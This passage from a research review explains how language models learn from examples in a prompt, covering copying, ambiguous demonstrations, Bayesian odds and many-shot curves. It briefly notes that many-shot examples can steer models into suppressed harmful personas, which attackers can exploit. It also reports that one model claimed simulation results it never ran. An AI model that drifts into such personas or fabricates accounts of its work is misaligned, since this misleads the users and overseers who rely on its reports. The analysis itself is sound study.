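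Yin and Steinhardt think a difference in measurement matters more. The 2022 work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Long documents repeat names and phrases, so copying helps with this even if it contributes little to following examples. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in three newly trained models. Two of them, in which layers were added during training or used repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. Even in these two, function-vector heads mattered more for following examples.

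Copying might still be necessary during training. In the models Yin and Steinhardt tracked, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning to copy may help a model learn the more complex process of inferring the task.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. They trained one in the ordinary way. For the other, they ignored the model's prediction wherever it could have found the next token by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which was 31.7% of the text. At the end of training, this second model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at continuing repeated random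 sequences. Having fewer predictions to learn from does not explain the drop. A third model, for which they ignored the same number of predictions at random, scored 93.5% on this test after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the one with copying discouraged.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as translating a word, with five examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct answer often appears among the examples. They therefore also ran a version in which the correct answer never appeared there.

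| Tasks and prompts | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, usual examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, usual examples | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, right answer kept out | 4.7% | 18.1% |

On average, the model could still follow examples, and function-vector heads still formed and mattered. This is evidence against the idea that a model has to become good at copying first, although accuracy was low throughout and the method weakened copying without removing it. A second pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, gave similar results.

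The results differ on the three sentence-level tasks, which are probably the closest to the refund desk. On these tasks, the ordinary model did far better with the usual examples, but it almost never found the right answer when the examples didn't contain it. Much of its success therefore seems to come from reusing labels. However, the 9.4% is not a fair estimate of how a model would do without copying. Wherever the modified training counted the prediction, copying would have given the wrong token, so the model probably learned to avoid repeating labels. That would explain why it did better when the right answer was missing from the examples.

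### The boost to words already in the prompt

Words in a prompt become more probable even when there is no sequence to continue. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, placed a single unrelated word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh. The model became more likely to answer "Promotion". They call this effect contextual entrainment and found it in all five models they tested. It typically multiplied a word's probability by 10 to 100.

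These words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A hundredfold increase raises a word from 1 in 10,000 to only 1%, so an unrelated word will rarely become the answer. The boost should matter more for a word that is already a plausible answer, as both labels are in the refund desk example.

Contextual entrainment seems to be largely separate from learning a task. For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues traced it to 36 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching those heads off removed most of the effect, but it lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling and translation prompts by at most about 3 percentage points.

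Larger models resist this effect better in some cases and worse in others. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models with between 111 million and 13 billion weights. As size increased, a random word's boost rose from 0.82 to 1.97 on the scale of the model's raw scores. A boost of b multiplies a word's odds against an unaffected word by eᵇ, so the multiplier rose from about 2.3 to about 7.2. False statements about the subject of the question had a larger effect, but it shrank with size, from 9.69 to 2.30.

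In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found in 26 models that whole sentences gain probability too. In one test, they put a true but unhelpful sentence, such as "Paris is part of France," before a question about which country Tokyo is in. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the instruction-trained version. Post-training therefore seems to weaken the effect without removing it.

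### Short labels and varied text

These findings predict that models will copy short, repeated answers more readily than varied text. In the refund desk example, "person" appears three times, always after the same marker. Induction heads and contextual entrainment both make the word more probable, and since the answer is only one word long, copying that word completes it. If the examples showed full replies to customers instead, each reply would be worded differently, and copying would not make any one continuation much more likely. The model would have to depend more on its representation of the task and on its trained default.

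Repetition probably matters more than length. If all six example replies opened with the same apology and closed with the same signature, a model would probably reproduce both, even where the apology made no sense. The model's tendency to produce short labels should be easiest to see when an instruction asks for something the examples don't show.

This is an extrapolation, because the experiments on function vectors almost all use tasks with one- or two-word answers. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) lists its focus on short outputs as a limitation. Most of the models are also small, and many are base models. Results with newer models are less clear. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors worked mainly when taken from certain tokens, such as the colon just before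 an answer. In Gemma 3, a newer Google model family, adding the vectors to prompts without examples failed to produce the task. The extraction method may explain this failure, since those models can follow examples. But a long reply, such as a letter to a customer, has no single token at which the model settles the answer, so it is unclear whether one vector could carry a task through it.

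## Examples that fit more than one rule

The refund desk's six examples fit both "asks for a refund" and "mentions a sum of money". The rule a model follows will depend on which of the two it was more likely to apply before it received the examples, whether it copies labels or forms a representation of the task.

### The odds between two rules

For two rival rules, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

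odds after the examples = odds before × the product, over the examples, of P(label | message, intended rule) / P(label | message, shortcut)

Suppose the model starts out favouring the shortcut 4 to 1, so the intended rule has a probability of 20%. Suppose also that it expects a label to match the true rule 95% of the time. The kettle message, which asks for $40 back, gets the label "person" under both rules, so it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1. Twenty messages like it would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

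The toaster message, "The toaster never worked and I want my money back", doesn't include an amount of money. The label "person" has a probability of 0.95 under the intended rule and 0.05 under the shortcut, so it is 19 times as likely under the intended rule. The labeled message is therefore an identifying example, which means that it fits the intended rule and is evidence against a rival rule.

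| Examples in the prompt | Odds, intended rule to shortcut | Probability of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Twenty that fit both rules | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The same twenty and one identifying example | 19 to 4 | 83% |
| The same twenty and two identifying examples | 361 to 4 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are independent and that the choice of messages carries no information about the rule. *Pedagogical learning* (2017), which models how a teacher picks examples, calls this kind of choice weak sampling. The term would fit if the company took messages from its inbox as they came and labelled them afterwards.

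A company that works this way may need many examples before it finds an identifying one. In the invented month of mail used earlier, the two rules disagree on only 38 of 1,000 messages. The chance that six messages picked at random include at least one of these is 1 − 0.962⁶, or about 21%. The chance rises to 54% with twenty messages and 95% with 78. Someone who knows what to look for needs only one message, chosen from those 38.

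The examples in a real prompt usually fit more than two rules. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), an early comparison of people and models on tasks with two possible readings, acknowledges that the number of readings could be infinite. Adding the toaster message would still leave "is about money" as a rival rule, because that message is also about money. The question "Is the $30 gift card valid in December?", labelled "reply", counts against both that rule and the original shortcut. But without the toaster message, it would leave "asks for a stated sum back" as a rival. The company therefore needs both messages, or a sentence that states the policy.

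### Which rule a model prefers

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which feature two GPT-3 models tended to follow when the examples fit more than one rule. The models were the base model davinci and the instruction-trained text-davinci-002. Each prompt had 16 examples, eight labelled "1" and eight labelled "0", and two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, every "1" was a positive film review and every "0" was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on 1,200 texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. An even split between the features meant the model had no overall preference.

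With reviews, davinci and text-davinci-002 both generally followed sentiment rather than topic, length, punctuation or particular words. With online comments, neither showed a clear preference between toxicity and features such as the religion mentioned. On tasks that involve two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to use shallow features like shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the relation in meaning that the dataset was built to test.

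A preference for meaning would help the refund desk, but it would hurt a company that wants staff to see every message with a sum in it, and that company could have written the same six examples. Si and colleagues therefore tried several ways of steering models towards the less usual feature. The table shows how often the models followed that feature, averaged over tasks.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
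|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction that names the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| A sentence after each example that explains its label | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Identifying examples in place of half the examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is far from what the odds calculation would predict. Eight identifying examples with a factor of 19 each would multiply the odds by about 17 billion, enough to overwhelm almost any starting preference. But text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature only about half the time on average, and the results varied widely between features. In one set of sentence pairs, identifying examples raised the model's use of genre (government documents or fiction) from 28.7% to 66.0%, and labels that named the genre raised it to 95.5%. When the intended feature was the presence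 of a word such as "not", identifying examples raised its use only from 34.7% to 35.4%.

Training can make a model much more responsive to a single example that identifies the rule. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) used prompts in which every example but one fitted two rules. If "a a b a" gives "b" and "g g j g" gives "j", the rule could be to pick the third letter or to pick the odd one out. The answer to "k i k k" shows which rule is right. The models solved the tasks when the prompt included the deciding example, but the researchers had first fine-tuned them on the same kinds of task.

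They also tested Gemma-2-2B without the deciding example. It was right 98% of the time when the rule was based on the letter's position, and 0.5% of the time when the rule was based on being the odd one out. The model strongly favored the position rule, even though neither rule seems more sensible in this artificial task. In two of the five tasks, the split was only about two to one.

### Shortcuts in reasoning models

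A model in reasoning mode, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has more opportunity to compare rules but can still settle on a shortcut. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to state their rule, and judged by hand whether it was the intended one.

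About 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. The figure was about 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, Claude was meant to pick the middle colour but used a rule based on how rarely each colour number occurred, and happened to get the right answer.

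The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people saw pictures and so had no colour numbers to mislead them. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave alongside correct answers. A model's stated rule may differ from the one it used, though the two matched in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

A model's choice of rule can also change from one run to the next. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the stated rule stayed in the same category (intended, unintended or incorrect) in only about 55% of the cases they could compare. Asking a model for its rule once may therefore not reveal which rule it will use next time.

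One right answer is weak evidence that a model has found the right rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for *ConceptARC at Scale*, each with three examples and ten test grids. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures were probably mistakes in applying the right rule. The researchers also had to correct 6.2% of the puzzles they first generated, because the rule was inconsistent or the examples were ambiguous. Evidently, people can easily introduce ambiguity even when they design examples to have a single answer.

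### Ambiguous and identifying examples compared

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a simple illustration. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so the answer for the USA could be Washington, D.C. or New York. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out "name the capital" and point to New York.

To measure the effect, they gave two Qwen3 models a country and asked for the sport their test paired with it, or a company and asked for an associated person, such as its founder. For each task they wrote ten ambiguous example pairs and ten identifying ones, and drew two, four or eight of them for each prompt. Both conditions drew test questions from the same list. The table lists accuracy with ambiguous examples first, then accuracy with identifying examples.

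| Task and number of examples | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| Sports, 2 | 12.2% / 17.6% | 26.5% / 42.1% |
| Sports, 4 | 15.1% / 41.0% | 26.7% / 54.2% |
| Sports, 8 | 16.4% / 55.9% | 20.2% / 60.2% |
| People, 2 | 73.5% / 90.8% | 71.3% / 94.0% |
| People, 4 | 77.5% / 95.0% | 70.8% / 93.1% |
| People, 8 | 82.0% / 99.0% | 64.8% / 84.5% |

Identifying examples worked better than ambiguous ones in every comparison. In the sports task, two identifying examples led to higher accuracy than eight ambiguous ones for both models, though only barely for the smaller model. Adding more ambiguous examples hardly helped, as the odds calculation would predict, while adding more identifying examples helped a great deal. In the people task, by contrast, the advantage of identifying examples stayed at roughly 20 points, and the larger model did worse with eight examples of either kind than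 with two.

Ambiguity may not explain the whole difference. The identifying sports examples used distinctive national or traditional sports, so they may also have shown the models what kind of answer to give. A second experiment avoids this problem by using arithmetic. The possible rules were addition, subtraction and multiplication, with the answer given as the remainder after dividing the result by 17. The inputs 0 and 0 are perfectly ambiguous because they give 0 under all three rules. The identifying examples used pairs of numbers that give a different answer under each rule.

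Tong and colleagues made 95% of the answers correct and spread the errors evenly over the other 16 possible answers. A correct identifying example is then 0.95/(0.05/16) = 304 times as likely under the true rule as under a rival. This factor is much larger than 0.95/0.05 = 19 because an error is unlikely to land on the exact answer that the rival predicts. After one identifying example, an ideal calculation puts an average of 4.1% of the probability on the wrong rules. Small transformers that the researchers trained on these tasks learned from identifying examples much more slowly. Their error rate was 49.9% after one, 6.3% after eight and 0.3% after 64.

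### Demonstrations made to teach

People tend to choose better examples when they mean to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of even numbers. Someone who draws three even numbers at random, and may repeat them, is as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". A good teacher takes this into account:

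P(teacher shows d | rule h) ∝ P(learner infers h | d)^α

Here d is a set of examples, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful set. At α = 0, the teacher chooses at random.

Ho and colleagues asked people to move across a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. On the trials that the researchers scored, people showing a partner the goal took a path that distinguished it from the other two 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach it.

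In a second experiment, some tile colours were safe and others reduced the score. People who were teaching took detours across safe coloured tiles and sometimes looped back over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task. A standard learning program that made no allowance for teaching still learned the colours' values better from these detours than from efficient routes.

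The gift card question serves the same purpose in the refund desk example as a detour. Few customers would send it, but it shows the limit of the policy. The result with the learning program suggests that such examples can help even if the model does not treat them as deliberate choices.

If a model does assume that its examples were chosen to teach, ambiguous examples can make matters worse. Suppose that labels are always correct, that the model again favours the shortcut 4 to 1, and that the author can either show the six original messages alone or add the toaster message. The six messages alone leave an ordinary learner with probabilities of 0.2 for the intended rule and 0.8 for the shortcut. The toaster message would settle the question, because its label differs between the rules. With α = 1, the author shows the six messages alone with these probabilities:

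- If the author means the refund rule, 0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 1/6
- If the author means the shortcut, 0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 4/9

An author who means the shortcut is therefore 8/3 times as likely to produce the ambiguous set as one who means the less obvious rule, and the odds in favour of the shortcut rise from 4 to 1 to about 10.7 to 1. In effect, the model infers that someone who meant the less obvious rule would have made it clear. This works against a user who meant that rule but didn't notice the ambiguity.

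Evidence on whether models make this assumption is indirect. A weaker assumption is that the examples are drawn at random from the cases a rule covers, and this assumption favours narrow rules. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and six powers of two (leaving out 1). Two random draws are therefore about 69 times (50/6)² more likely to be 2 and 8 if the rule is "powers of two" than if it is "even numbers".

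Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini sets of numbers and asked which others belonged with them. They compared its answers with Bayesian models, and the one without a preference for narrow rules fitted worst. That is consistent with o1-mini treating the numbers as draws from the concept. But it may also be because o1-mini generalizes very little, since it rarely accepted any other numbers when given only one. GPT-4o and two other models behaved less systematically.

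An earlier study, *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 matched people on most patterns of inductive reasoning about properties, but not on the following one. People who learn that flies have some property may expect bees to have it too. If they then hear that orangutans also have it, they can become less confident about bees, because the property no longer seems specific to insects. People's assumptions about how someone chose the facts influence this effect.

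Newer models seem able to reason about teaching when the task calls for it. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), models chose what to reveal to a learner, and an inference about what the learner didn't know best explained most models' choices. That ability may not carry over when the model is the learner and has to work out why a user picked six particular messages.

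### Asking or guessing

A person who noticed that the refund examples fit two rules might ask which one the company meant. Models seldom ask for clarification, at least when a question is ambiguous, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026). Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a part that different actresses played in different films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also wrongly flagged many clear ones. When asked the question itself, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant passages made all the models less likely to ask.

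These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the ambiguity was in the question rather than in a set of examples. The refund desk's prompt makes a clarifying question even less likely, because every example ends with one of two words. The company would do better to raise the question itself before using the prompt, for example by asking the model to list several rules that fit the six messages and then adding messages on which those rules disagree.

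## How behaviour changes as examples are added

Ambiguous examples may not change a model's preference, however many the prompt contains. Each example that clearly favours one behaviour should push the model further towards it. But if training has given the model a strong default, the first few examples may barely change its answers, and a few dozen more may then reverse them.

### The log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour

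Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues derive a formula for this curve in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. If the refund desk's examples show the relabelled policy, which sends staff the changes of address instead of the refunds, the formula tracks the odds that the model follows the examples rather than its default.

1. Before any examples, the demonstrated behaviour has some probability p. Its log-odds are b = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative if the default is the more likely of the two.
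2. By Bayes' rule, an example that fits the demonstrated behaviour and contradicts the default adds to the log-odds. If every example added the same amount, the total would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples.
3. Earlier studies of long prompts found that each further example brings a smaller gain. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute A/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. These contributions add up to roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α).
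4. The log-odds after N examples are then b + γN^(1−α), and the probability of the demonstrated behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

One intermediate equation in the paper has inconsistent signs, but the final model agrees with step 4.

With the invented values γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are b + √N. The table compares a moderate default (b = −4) with a strong one (b = −8).

| Examples | Log-odds, b = −4 | Probability | Log-odds, b = −8 | Probability |
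|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | −8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 6 | 99.8% | 2 | 88% |

The midpoint, where the two behaviours are equally likely, comes at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) examples. With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling b quadruples the midpoint, for example from 16 examples to 64. γ depends on how clearly each example separates the two behaviours, and it is 0 for examples that fit both equally well.

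The discount depends on the number of examples, not on their position in the prompt. With α = 0.5, 64 examples have eight times the effect of one, but the last example doesn't necessarily have the least influence.

### Why a short test can miss the switch

Suppose b is −8 and the company tries prompts with up to eight examples. With eight, the model follows the new policy only 0.56% of the time, so the company has a 43% chance of seeing it do so at least once in 100 independent tests. A straight line through the results for zero and eight examples would predict that the model follows the policy about 7% of the time with 100 examples, whereas the formula gives 88%.

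After testing with only a few examples, a company might give up on a prompt that would have worked with more. A more serious mistake is to conclude from such a test that a model is immune to some unwanted behaviour. A long conversation, or software that keeps adding past cases to the prompt, could then take the model past the midpoint of a change in behaviour that the test never reached. Attackers can do the same on purpose with harmful examples.

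Log-odds give an earlier warning than counts of answers. In this example they rise from −8 with no examples to −6.59 with two and −5.17 with eight, which are gains of 1.41 and 2.83 over the no-example level. Quadrupling the number of examples doubled the gain, so 4^(1−α) = 2, which gives α = 0.5 and a midpoint of 64 examples. The company would need access to the model's probabilities to make this forecast, and the result is sensitive to small measurement errors. If it measured the second gain as 2.6 instead of 2.83, the same calculation would put the midpoint at about 103.

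The change is also less sudden than it looks. With b = −8, the rise from 12% to 88% takes 64 further examples, so no single example switches the model from one behaviour to the other. The rise looks abrupt because it follows a long flat stretch, and it looks even more abrupt on the logarithmic scale that researchers often use for the number of examples.

### Personas and activation steering

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on personas that post-training normally suppresses. They used five sets of statements, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set had 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest, so a model could not adopt the persona by repeating one word.

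The prompts contained up to 128 answered questions, laid out as earlier turns of a conversation. For each number of examples, the researchers drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability of the persona's answer to a new question. They used the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In all three, the averages roughly followed the S-shaped curve that the formula predicts.

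Despite being much larger, Llama-3.1-70B began to match a persona after only a few examples. Under the formula, the switch with flipped sentiment labels could be slower because the default is stronger or because each example provides weaker evidence.

The study also varied activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal vectors as it processes a prompt. To find the vector for a persona, the researchers averaged the model's activations over answers that fitted the persona, and subtracted the average for answers that did not. They added the result at one layer, multiplied by a strength m. In the formula, steering contributes a constant:

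log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a measures how strongly the model responds to the vector. In the example with b = −4, a steering term of +2 would move the midpoint from 16 examples to 4, and a term of −2 would move it to 36. The measured curves shifted in these directions. At large strengths the pattern broke down and the answers drifted towards 50%, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect at all in another small model, Phi-4-mini.

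For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The researchers held out steering strengths, not numbers of examples, so they had always fitted the formula to prompts with up to 128 examples at other strengths. The result shows that the formula can fill in the probabilities for a missing strength, but not that it could predict behaviour at 100 examples from tests with eight.

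The correlation also describes averages over 100 prompts. A single prompt might switch well before or after the average midpoint, and Bigelow and colleagues note that their model fits the averages better than the raw data. A company that always sends the same examples would still need to test its own prompt.

Later work also casts doubt on treating steering as a lasting change to the model's starting point. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models a series of coin tosses and used steering to change their estimate of how often the coin landed heads. In two models with 8 billion weights, sixteen new tosses undid the effect, while a neutral passage of similar length left it in place. Under the formula, the steering term should have remained, with the new evidence added to it. The effect persisted in a third model with a different internal design.

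### Where more examples bring little

The persona study was a favourable setting for the formula, because Bigelow and colleagues deliberately picked behaviours that models can carry out but rarely show by default, and whose rate was expected to approach 100% within 128 examples. The curve describes a choice between things a model can already do. On a task the model can't do well, more examples may lead it to attempt the right thing without succeeding.

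*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the study of very long prompts closest to the refund desk. In it, two Llama models sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The 8-billion-weight model's accuracy rose steadily until the prompt held 50 to 70 examples per category (3,850 to 5,390 in all), then levelled off. The 70-billion-weight model did better with fewer examples but lost accuracy at the largest number.

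Results differed on other kinds of task. Upasani and colleagues found that as examples were added, the larger model kept improving at extracting information from documents but improved only slightly at translation. On some tests with short, fixed answers, the first few examples improved performance sharply and further ones helped little, as one would expect if the examples mainly showed the model which answers to choose from.

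Scores can also be lower with more examples. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B got 76% of a set of science questions right with 256 examples and 73% with 512. That drop could be chance if the test had only a few hundred questions. The same paper shows more clearly that the best number of examples depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B did best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's score on a grammar test stayed between 50% and 60% with no clear trend.

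For small models on familiar tasks, a few examples may be enough. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 9 billion weights on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A few examples that represented each label matched or beat larger sets, though the result varied with the model and dataset.

Adding examples with worked reasoning seems to help mainly models that reason before they answer. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 solved problems, each with its intermediate steps. Models without a reasoning mode, including one with 70 billion parameters, gave unstable results and often got worse as examples were added. Reasoning models generally improved. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its written reasoning became 24%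 shorter.

To check whether the reasoning mode mattered, Chung and colleagues switched it off and kept the same 128 examples. Accuracy fell to 65.8% on geometry and from 91.3% to 88.2% on number theory. On questions about detective stories, the same model scored 72.7% with the mode on or off. The geometry comparison starts at 16 examples, so it doesn't show that 128 solved problems work better than none. Improving on no examples is a harder test, since Cheng and colleagues rarely saw worked examples help strong models with mathematics.

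Adding examples helped least when models had to imitate expert play. In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) gave models recordings of an expert at six tasks, then had the models play. A prompt could hold up to 512 complete episodes and a million tokens. It did not state the rules of the games, so the models had to combine the recordings with what they already knew. The researchers tested eight models but varied the number of recordings for only seven.

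| Task | What happened as recordings were added |
|---|---|
| Chess against a very weak program | Little change, and the models lost most games |
| Crosswords | Little change for most models, worse results for two |
| An Atari shooting game | A slight gain from the first recording, none from later ones |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | Most models gained from one or two recordings, then declined |
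| Noughts and crosses, shown as text | o1-mini and o1-preview reached expert level at 256 recordings |
| Walking to a target on a grid | Gemini models improved when given coordinates, but most models got worse when given a map made of characters |

Ruoss and colleagues checked whether the models could use the recordings at all. They showed each model one episode and then tested it on the same episode, so that copying the expert's moves was enough. Every model except o1-mini did well. The others could therefore find and repeat an action in the prompt, but many could not play well from a new position even with hundreds of episodes in the prompt.

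The researchers do not settle on a reason. The recordings may be a poor way to convey a strategy, or the models may have trouble using so much dense material at once. The chess results suggest a third possibility, that the models recognised the task but lacked the skill. The declines on the cheetah and grid tasks are harder to explain, because the models still made mostly legal moves but chose worse ones. All eight models date from 2024. Newer models may play much better, but higher scores alone would not show that they gain more from additional recordings.

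### Whether the process is Bayesian

The formula for the persona curves comes from Bayes' rule but departs from the simplest Bayesian account. If examples were independent pieces of evidence, the log-odds would grow in proportion to N and α would be 0. With α = 0.5, 100 examples have only ten times the effect of one on the log-odds.

A good fit is also weak evidence about how a model works. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted an earlier Bayesian curve to GPT-2 models of several sizes. The curve was about as accurate as existing formulas that don't assume Bayesian learning, though its terms have a clearer meaning.

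In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) proposed a stricter test based on the martingale property. This property requires that, if the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian model's prediction should stay the same on average when the model generates further data itself, because invented data contains no new evidence.

A coin shows how it works. Suppose an ideal observer, who at first considers every bias equally likely, has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3. Now let the observer imagine that toss. With probability 2/3 it is heads, and the prediction becomes 9/13. With probability 1/3 it is tails, and the prediction becomes 8/13. The average is

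2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

so the imagined toss changes nothing on average.

Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian by giving models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 the results of 50 coin tosses and having them generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 more tosses, although GPT-4 did not always pass. Failures were more frequent over 100 tosses. Every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one with short statements about symptoms and disease. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

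That conclusion is strongest for the short continuations because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, small lapses accumulate in long ones. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayes' rule at each step would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues also used biased coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, but reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the error came from poor starting beliefs. The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues tested how predictions respond to evidence in the prompt, while Falck and colleagues tested whether predictions stay consistent as the model continues the data on its own.

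Li and colleagues measured how firmly a model holds a prediction. They showed models a series of tosses, added new ones, and calculated how many new tosses the old series was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones. In nine models with between 8 and 397 billion weights, they were worth 20 to 53, and larger models came no closer to 64. The gap could be wider when the prompt summarised the tosses instead of listing them. When the models first reasoned and wrote down the counts, 64 old tosses were worth 58 to 67 new ones.

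Reasoning also made a large difference on a more complex problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented eight protein types, gave models the exact probabilities of test results for each type, and asked them to update their beliefs after each test. Without reasoning, the models soon departed from Bayes' rule. By the end, they put over 30 percentage points less probability on the true type than an ideal observer that chose its own tests.

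With reasoning switched on, the models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as accurately as the ideal observer did. On a harder version with no simple solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. It matched the ideal observer once it could run code.

These results show that a reasoning model can carry out a Bayesian calculation when the prompt supplies the probabilities. But when a model has to infer a policy from six labelled messages, the prompt doesn't state how likely each label is under each rule. A model that can do the first calculation may still weigh the messages in some other way, especially if the prompt asks for a one-word answer with no reasoning.

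Measurements inside models give the Bayesian side some support. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, fed six open models sequences from 40 artificial random processes. At the best layer, a linear readout of the models' activations recovered 83% to 99% of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs. This doesn't show that the models use the information, but it is hard to see why they would compute it so accurately if they didn't.

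*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* argues that training rewards good predictions on text like the training data, where Bayesian inference is the best strategy, but does little to determine what a model does with unfamiliar prompts. A prompt with hundreds of nearly identical examples is unlike most text, so a curve fitted to short prompts may fail on long ones, where a company most wants a forecast. It is safer to measure behaviour at the largest number of examples the system will use, and to rely on the curve only between measured points.

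## Sensitivity to order, layout and the choice of correct examples

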